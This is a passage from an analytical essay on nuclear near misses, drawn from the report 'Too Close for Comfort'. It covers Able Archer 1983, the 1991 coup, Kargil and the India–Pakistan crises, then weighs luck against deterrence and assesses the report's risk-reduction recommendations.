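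Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack. Under Operation RYAN, its officers abroad watched for military preparations and unusual contacts between Western leaders. Soviet planners also thought that NATO might use an exercise to hide a real first strike. NATO had just flown 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence. During Able Archer, commanders moved to their wartime headquarters and practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some personnel referred to bomber sorties as nuclear "strikes". By coincidence, coded traffic between London and Washington had also increased after the American invasion of Grenada in October, and such consultations were on RYAN's checklist of possible warning signs.

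Some people in Washington saw the problem beforehand. Robert McFarlane, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, later said he had serious misgivings about such a realistic drill. Lewis and colleagues write that these worries led to Reagan's removal from the scenario, though they note a dispute about whether he was ever meant to take part.

The reported Soviet military activity was considerable. Air forces in Eastern Europe went on higher alert on 8–9 November. The Soviet Union dispersed 75 mobile SS-20 missiles, brought some intercontinental missiles to combat readiness and sent submarines under the Arctic ice. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, moved to a wartime bunker on 2 November, five days before Lewis and colleagues say Able Archer began, although other accounts start the exercise on the 2nd. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether these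 movements were a reaction to NATO or part of regular Soviet exercises.

The intelligence was unreliable too. On 8 and 9 November, Moscow told the KGB's London office that American bases had gone on alert. "Too Close for Comfort" calls this claim false in one footnote, but says in another that American bases around the Soviet Union were on a higher alert before the exercise.

Soviet officers have disputed that there was a war scare. General Andrian Danilevich, then on the General Staff, said nobody there believed an attack was imminent. General Ivan Yesin said they knew it was an exercise but "couldn't fully eliminate the possibility" of a strike. On 9 November Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO, also reported that the exercise was not a cover for an attack. There is no evidence of what Moscow did with his message, and in 2014 the records of how the Politburo and General Staff reacted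 were still closed.

Western assessments differed. A British defence intelligence paper of May 1984 described the Soviet reaction as unprecedented, but a Special National Intelligence Estimate from the same year found that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Lewis and colleagues mistakenly call this estimate British; such estimates are joint assessments by the American intelligence agencies. They also report that the State Department asked for a "sanitized version" to give to NATO allies, which also suggests that the estimate was American.

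Americans later revised that reassuring judgment. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990, and the government released the review in 2015. Part of it dealt with Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe who saw reports of the Soviet alert and decided not to recommend a matching one. According to The Raven's commentary *1983's close brush with nuclear war*, the board thought his choice had turned out well but that he had made it without knowing enough. The commentary also reports that Soviet crews were loading bombers with nuclear weapons.

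The State Department's historians released more documents in 2021. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, wrote that these showed the two countries had come closer to war than historians and many officials had realised. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, counts the story of a near-war among the myths of the period.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether Soviet forces were on an unusual alert with whether Soviet leaders believed that NATO was about to attack. The forces could have been on alert without the leaders believing this. The alert was dangerous either way, because if Perroots had recommended a matching one, Soviet officers could have taken it as confirmation of their fears. But no available evidence shows a Soviet leader considering a launch, so Able Archer is a doubtful case of near nuclear use by the report's own definition.

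Lewis and colleagues conclude that states should refrain from large exercises when tension is high, and should explain the ones they do hold. Able Archer supports that advice even if there was no war scare, since postponing a drill does little harm. Their other example, Brasstacks, supports it less clearly. In that exercise, held in 1986–87, India put 400,000 troops within 100 miles of Pakistan without giving full notice. Lewis and colleagues see reason to believe that the Indian army chief, General Sundarji, wanted to provoke a war in which India could destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme, though historians dispute this. If Sundarji did want war, better communication with Pakistan would not have solved the problem.

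### The 1991 coup and the limits of hotlines

On 18 August 1991, Soviet officials trying to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev cut him off from the outside world. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, took Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, and coup leaders already held the other two. Yazov also ordered the armed forces to increase their combat readiness. Gorbachev was without his briefcase for about three days.

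It is uncertain whether the plotters could have ordered a first strike. Lewis and colleagues are more confident that the plotters could have authorised retaliation, which would have made a false warning of an American attack during those days particularly dangerous. The nuclear commanders later insisted that they had never been at risk of losing control of the weapons, and the journalist David Hoffman thinks they would probably have refused the plotters' orders. Nobody appears to have tried to give such an order. The coup was a serious failure of command and control, but the evidence does not show that it came close to nuclear use.

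Lewis and colleagues also cite the coup as one reason for their scepticism about hotlines, the direct lines that let rival governments talk in a crisis. When Gorbachev picked up his telephone to the nuclear forces, it was dead. Chinese officials did not answer the American hotline in 1999, after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after a Chinese fighter hit an American spy plane. During Brasstacks, India and Pakistan activated their line only after the American ambassador had secured an agreement to resolve the crisis. They conclude that a hotline works only if somebody answers it and both sides trust each other to want a way out.

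The examples show that governments cannot count on a hotline, but they do not show that hotlines are useless. Gorbachev's dead telephone is weak evidence about communication between states, since it was a line to his own forces. The report also cites a claim that Moscow and Washington never used their hotline in a crisis, but both governments used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war.

### Kargil, 1999

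In May 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Indian intelligence spotted Pakistani troops and militants near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India responded with air strikes. At the end of the month Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said his country would "not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal" to protect its territory. According to Lewis and colleagues, Pakistani leaders had assumed their new arsenal would let them act more boldly, and misjudged how India would react.

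"Too Close for Comfort" also states as fact that Pakistan moved nuclear weapons out of storage, but the evidence is less solid than that. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to Bill Clinton, wrote that Clinton asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif at their July meeting in Washington whether he knew that his military had begun preparing its nuclear arsenal. Sharif later said he had known nothing about it and was "taken aback". He blamed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf.

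Sharif was repeating what Clinton had told him, so his statement does not independently confirm the movement. Sharif also had a motive to blame Musharraf, who overthrew him that October. In his memoir, Musharraf dismissed talk of preparing a nuclear strike and wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational. The two men also contradict each other about the incursion; Musharraf says Sharif knew all about it.

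If the American information was right, Pakistan had taken a physical step towards nuclear use, and its elected leader may not have known. That would place Kargil closer to use than most of these nine cases, but not as close as B-59. There is no evidence of an order to prepare an attack, and a state may also move warheads to protect them or to make a threat.

Clinton persuaded Sharif to withdraw his forces. According to Riedel, Sharif was afraid that fundamentalists at home would turn on him and needed an agreement that let him save face, which may explain why a mediator helped. But Indian troops had already retaken some of the heights, so Clinton's pressure was not the only reason to retreat.

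### The 2001–02 standoff and May 2025

After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India and Pakistan kept a million soldiers at high readiness for ten months. The danger peaked in May 2002, after another attack in Jammu. Musharraf, by then president, refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first. India's defence minister said that a nuclear exchange would destroy Pakistan, while India would lose only part of its population. Lewis and colleagues describe threats in 2002 but no movement of warheads. The standoff therefore appears to have been further from nuclear use than Kargil, although a conventional war between armies of that size could quickly have brought it closer.

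American officials again helped to end it. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, announced a pledge by Musharraf to act against terrorist groups, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told Pakistan's generals to stop threatening to use weapons they could not possibly use. Lewis and colleagues therefore count outside mediation as part of what prevents escalation. But they also report that India assumed Washington would step in before a limited war became nuclear. A government that expects intervention may take more risks, and the intervention may come too late.

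The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a more recent test. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May. Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks followed. On 10 May President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire and said the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked him. India denied any mediation and said the two militaries had agreed to stop after a Pakistani general telephoned his Indian counterpart.

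Both accounts may be partly true, since American officials were speaking to both governments and the generals still had to settle the terms. The episode fits the finding on mediation but supports it less strongly than Kargil, when Sharif flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw. The episode also counts somewhat against the pessimism about hotlines, because the direct military line worked while the two countries were still attacking each other.

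## Did luck prevent nuclear use?

Lewis and colleagues write that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", given how many times miscalculation or error nearly led to nuclear use. They do not attribute the absence of nuclear war to luck alone. They call deterrence "not the only plausible explanation" and write that individuals averted disaster on several occasions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance".

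"Too Close for Comfort" argues that errors and misperceptions have repeatedly pushed people towards using nuclear weapons. Some of these incidents ended safely because somebody made a choice that the rules did not require, or even forbade. Another person in the same post might have chosen differently. On this view, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not show that deterrence and command and control are reliable. Similar incidents are likely to happen again, so nobody should count on the same result.

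Deterrence only partly competes with luck as an explanation. It is meant to restrain a government that is deciding whether to attack, and it does little to restrain one that believes it is already under attack. Lewis and colleagues also argue that deterrence works by taking risks, so it should be expected to produce near misses. Pakistan's strategy towards India relies on the possibility that a limited war could get out of control. Richard Nixon, who used nuclear forces to pressure Moscow and Hanoi in October 1969, later wrote that an adversary who thinks a president rash will hesitate to push too far. But fear of retaliation may also have made officers and leaders slower to believe an alarm, in which case deterrence helped to end some of the near misses it had helped to cause.

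### What stopped each case

The claim about disobedience is easier to check than the claim about luck. The table sorts the 13 cases by what ended the danger or kept it from growing.

| Case | What happened | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submarine B-59, 1962 | Savitsky consulted two officers and surfaced; Arkhipov later called him back from diving | Consent rule, then one officer's restraint |
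| British alert, 1962 | Macmillan avoided visible preparations | Leader's restraint |
| U-2 over Chukotka, 1962 | The pilot realised where he was and turned for home | Pilot's own correction |
| Penkovsky signal, 1962 | Cowell withheld it; the CIA checked it | Broken rule and cross-check |
| Israel, 1973 | Meir refused Dayan's request | Leader's restraint |
| NORAD, 1979 | Radars and satellites showed no attack | Cross-check |
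| NORAD, 1980 | Radars and satellites showed no attack | Cross-check |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Petrov reported a false alarm | Broken rule |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Perroots did not recommend a matching alert | Officer's restraint |
| Soviet coup, 1991 | Nobody appears to have tried to order a launch | No safeguard tested |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Radar tracking showed it would miss Russia | Cross-check |
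| Kargil, 1999 | Sharif agreed to withdraw after meeting Clinton | Leader's restraint, with mediation |
| Kashmir standoff, 2001–02 | American officials obtained a pledge from Musharraf | Leaders' restraint, with mediation |

Only Petrov and Cowell clearly departed from procedure, so it is too strong to say that people "often" did. Cowell guessed correctly, but the CIA received the same signal and only checked it further, so it is hard to argue that his silence prevented a war.

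Petrov's is therefore the only one of the 13 cases where disobedience might have been decisive. Even counting the Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979, this is weak evidence for a general rule about disobedience.

The rule requiring three officers' consent helped on B-59 because, according to *Too Close for Comfort*, it let Arkhipov object without disobeying anyone. Savitsky would have broken his instructions by firing while submerged, with an intact hull and no order from Moscow.

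Following the rules was not always safe either. In June 1980, the Pentagon kept escalating, as its procedure required, after NORAD had judged the warning false. In October 1962, the fighters sent to escort the lost U-2 carried nuclear missiles because of the alert rules. The cases support a more modest claim than the one about disobedience, namely that the rules did not reliably produce the safe outcome and people sometimes had to intervene.

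### Does good judgment count as luck?

Lewis and colleagues distinguish good judgment, meaning trained judgment, from what they call prudent judgment. A prudent officer recognises what is unknown at the time and has a practical sense of what is possible. Acting prudently may mean disobeying an order. Lewis and colleagues insist that prudent judgment is more than gut feeling, although Petrov spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut".

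In this debate, a good outcome is lucky to the extent that the controls meant to secure it did not bring it about. Petrov's decision can therefore be both skilful and lucky. He had reasons for doubting the alarm, but the Soviet system required him to pass it on, so his refusal can't be credited to the system.

Chance also affected who was on duty. Petrov was covering another officer's shift, and Lewis and colleagues think his scientific background let him analyse the data as regular operators could not. If they are right, a warning might have reached Andropov had a regular operator been on duty. Arkhipov was on B-59 because, as the brigade's chief of staff, he had to travel on one of its four boats, and the stricter consent rule probably applied there only because he was aboard. Ketov's account of the blocked stairway describes a clearer case of luck, since no rule or decision had put a signals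 officer in Savitsky's way.

How much it mattered who was on duty depends on what other officers would have done, and there is a little evidence about that. None of the frequent Soviet false alarms that General Yarynich described led to a launch, so officers other than Petrov must have handled some of them safely. The American duty officers of 1979 and 1980 also doubted what their screens showed. Caution may therefore be common among people in these jobs, in which case the outcome would usually have been the same with a different officer on duty. But most of those officers faced their alarms in peacetime and could consult other sensors. Savitsky, who called for the torpedo, had neither advantage.

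### Tertrais and Pelopidas

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais rejects the view that the world has repeatedly been on the brink of nuclear use. In *“On the Brink”—Really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had behaved prudently, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear use.

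Many of the individual cases support his view. The British alert and the Penkovsky signal were a long way from nuclear use, and the sensors contradicted both NORAD alarms almost at once. Politicians can also exaggerate near misses for their own reasons. After the fighting of May 2025, Donald Trump said he had stopped what could have been a bad nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The Nautilus Institute's *How to assess nuclear threats in the twenty first century* cites studies by Indian and Pakistani specialists who found that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one.

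Tertrais also makes a more positive case for deterrence. In an article on its record, Tertrais points out that India and Pakistan fought three wars before both had nuclear weapons, and argues that neither has launched significant air or land operations against the other since the late 1980s. Kargil may have been too small to contradict that claim, but the strikes of May 2025 are hard to reconcile with it. In any case, a good record of preventing deliberate war is weak evidence about the danger of a war started by mistake.

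Although they reach different conclusions, Tertrais and Lewis's team both credit careful people with preventing nuclear use. Tertrais considers this care a dependable feature of how states handle nuclear weapons, while "Too Close for Comfort" treats it as something states have benefited from but cannot guarantee. The dozens of incidents that ended safely favour Tertrais, since care that appears so regularly is unlikely to be a fluke. B-59 is the hardest case for him because one officer's restraint had to make up for another's lack of it.

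Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the 2014 report, developed the argument about luck further in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), where he argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger. He studied how French officials and experts experienced and later interpreted the Cuban missile crisis, and found some of the sources of this overconfidence in a particularly acute form. He also disputes the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce fear, which then makes leaders cautious. If a government was not frightened during the crisis, it could not have learned caution from the safe outcome.

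The question of luck matters in practice because a government that credits its own skill for a safe outcome may run the same risk again. Lewis and colleagues similarly write that people tend to forget near misses as non-events. But Kalanyos, in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, a study of the 1983 war scare, finds that experiences of nuclear luck can also make decision-makers more careful. Ronald Reagan may be an example, since he wrote in his memoirs that he gradually realised many Soviet officials feared an American first strike. Leaders can only learn such a lesson if they find out that they had a narrow escape, which secrecy often prevents.

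### What 13 escapes can prove

Simple arithmetic shows how much the record leaves open. If, for illustration, the 13 cases were independent and each had the same probability p of ending in nuclear use, the chance that none did would be (1 − p)¹³.

| Risk in each case | Chance of 13 escapes | Chance of at least one use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 88% | 12% |
| 5% | 51% | 49% |
| 20% | 5% | 95% |

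If each case had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, avoiding it in every case was the likely outcome. At 5% per case the odds were about even, and at 20% avoiding it took a great deal of luck. The record is evidence against the 20% figure, because an outcome without nuclear use is 16 times as likely at 1% as at 20%. But that outcome is less than twice as likely at 1% as at 5%, so the record is only weak evidence for 1% over 5%.

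The assumptions are also unrealistic. The four cases from late 1962 were connected, and the risk surely differed from one case to another. If the incident aboard the submarine B-59 had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear use and the other 12 cases had none, the chance of all 13 passing without nuclear use would be 67%. That figure would depend only on B-59, however long the list was.

Any incident that remains secret almost certainly ended without nuclear use, since a government could hardly hide a nuclear explosion in war. Undisclosed incidents therefore don't necessarily make the picture worse, as people often assume. If 13 incidents all ended without nuclear use, a risk above about 21% per incident is implausible, because the chance of avoiding use in all of them would be below one in 20. With 60 incidents, the same test rules out a risk above about 5%. Multiplied by the number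 of incidents, both limits allow for up to roughly three expected uses over the whole period. A longer list would mean that alarms were more common but less dangerous on average, and the total risk would be about as uncertain as before. Finding a hidden case comparable to the B-59 incident would change the estimate more.

Survivorship bias is a different problem, because only survivors can look back, and they would see a record without nuclear war even if the danger had been high. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that a bias of this kind has shaped research on nuclear weapons. The point applies best to an all-out war between the superpowers. Many people could have survived a single nuclear torpedo off Cuba or a limited exchange over Kashmir, so the absence of these smaller uses is still informative about the danger.

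The figure of 60 comes from *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), which compiles about that many historical incidents and sets out 14 ways a nuclear war could begin. One main branch of the model covers deliberate first strikes, and the other covers first strikes by a state that wrongly believes it is retaliating. In the model, a state goes to nuclear war when its inclination to use nuclear weapons exceeds its threshold for using them. Both can change with events and with who is in office.

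Baum and colleagues use B-59 to illustrate the idea. By some accounts, Savitsky crossed his threshold and Arkhipov did not, while by others Savitsky never crossed it. Estimating a probability from the incidents would require judging how close each one came to nuclear use, and they note that experts disagree about this, citing Lewis and Tertrais as holding opposite views. They give no estimate because any figure would involve too much guesswork.

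The disagreement matters because the plausible range of risk is so wide. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has written on nuclear risk, regards a one-in-100-million chance per year that deterrence fails as acceptable. At 1% per year, a child born today would have less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war over an expected lifetime of about 85 years. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not rule out a 1% annual risk, because a constant risk at that level would still leave a 45% chance of 80 years without one.

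### Has the danger of an accident fallen?

A sceptic could accept all this about the Cold War and still doubt that it applies now. The historian Francis Gavin writes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that the Cuban missile crisis was arguably the last real threat of thermonuclear war. When Lewis and her colleagues wrote, there were two-thirds fewer warheads than in 1986. In 1991 and 1992, Washington and Moscow pledged to take tactical nuclear weapons off their ships and attack submarines, which made another incident like the one on B-59 less likely. NORAD changed its equipment and its rules after the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

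These are good reasons to think some of the old dangers have shrunk. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation*, the day-to-day likelihood of nuclear use is probably still lower than in the Cold War but is increasing because of politics, new technology and changes in military doctrine.

Repairs also tend to address the last failure, and the next false alarm could have a cause that nobody has thought to guard against. Lewis and colleagues cite the sociologist John Downer, who describes accidents caused by a reasonable technical assumption that turns out to be wrong. Engineers can't easily test for such a mistake, because they don't know they are making it. Sunlight reflecting towards a Soviet satellite may have been one such case.

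### Five recommendations

Lewis and colleagues make five recommendations, which they say could reduce reliance on luck and prudent judgment until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The recommendation to buy time for decisions best fits the false alarms. American officers used extra minutes to compare their sensors, and Russian officers used them to follow the Norwegian rocket until it was clearly heading elsewhere.

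Taking missiles off high alert, in phases and perhaps by treaty, would give leaders more time to decide. They could do this faster through matching statements, as they did on tactical weapons in 1991 and 1992. Lewis and colleagues also suggest keeping more weapons in reserve, storing warheads separately from missiles, and promising to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Another proposal is for every nuclear-armed state to aim its missiles at the open ocean by default, as Russia and the United States already do. But this helps only if a missile is launched by accident. A president who believed a false warning would order a launch at real targets, which crews can restore quickly.

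Lewis and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between safety and readiness. Keeping warheads off missiles prevents a launch on a false alarm, but it also prevents a launch before a real attack destroys the missiles. Baum and colleagues write that high alert makes an accidental launch more likely but is believed to make a deliberate attack less likely. The right alert level depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

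The case for slowing the launch process seems strong for the United States and Russia. Both have missiles on submarines that are hard to find, so they could still retaliate after losing their silo missiles. The usual objection is that in a crisis both sides might rush to put their forces back on alert, and the side that finished first would have an advantage. The 1999 Kargil conflict gives that objection some weight, because American officials believed Pakistan was preparing its warheads, even though it reportedly keeps them apart from their delivery systems in peacetime. But separate storage still adds hours or days to a process that could otherwise take minutes, and it gives others a chance to notice and intervene.

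The remaining recommendations are less developed:

- Rival states should build trust through regular meetings between soldiers, politicians and outside experts, as they did towards the end of the Cold War.
- They should avoid large military exercises when tension is high.
- More people should take part in nuclear decisions, perhaps as a "nuclear jury" that includes elected representatives.
- Those who handle the weapons should learn more about their effects, since simulations have replaced the test explosions that earlier generations witnessed.

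The jury could help set policy, but it could not meet during a half-hour missile flight. Lewis and colleagues also recognise that their cases conflict on whether involving more people helps. It slows a decision, which helped on B-59, but Petrov may have reduced the danger by keeping the decision from his superiors.

The training that "Too Close for Comfort" proposes raises a similar difficulty. It would teach officers to use good judgment and pay attention to their own intuition. This could help one officer distrust a false alarm, but it could also encourage another to ignore an order to stand down. Savitsky may have been following his intuition when he reportedly ordered a nuclear torpedo readied in 1962.

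### The case against risk reduction

Ten years after co-writing these recommendations, Pelopidas turned against nuclear risk reduction, the broader policy they belong to. In *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction* (2024), he and the political scientist Kjølv Egeland argued that the agenda encourages overconfidence in managing nuclear danger and can become a substitute for disarmament. This follows from his work on luck. If past safety depended partly on things nobody controlled, a government cannot fully keep a promise to manage the risk. It may also use that promise to justify keeping its weapons.

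The best reply is that a measure can reduce a danger even if no one knows how large the danger is. Storing a warhead apart from its missile prevents a launch within minutes, whether the next false alarm comes from a computer chip, a research rocket or something no one has imagined. Waiting for disarmament would leave the missiles ready to fire, possibly for decades. The criticism has more force against new hotlines or ocean targeting, which let governments say they have acted but leave the weapons as ready as before.
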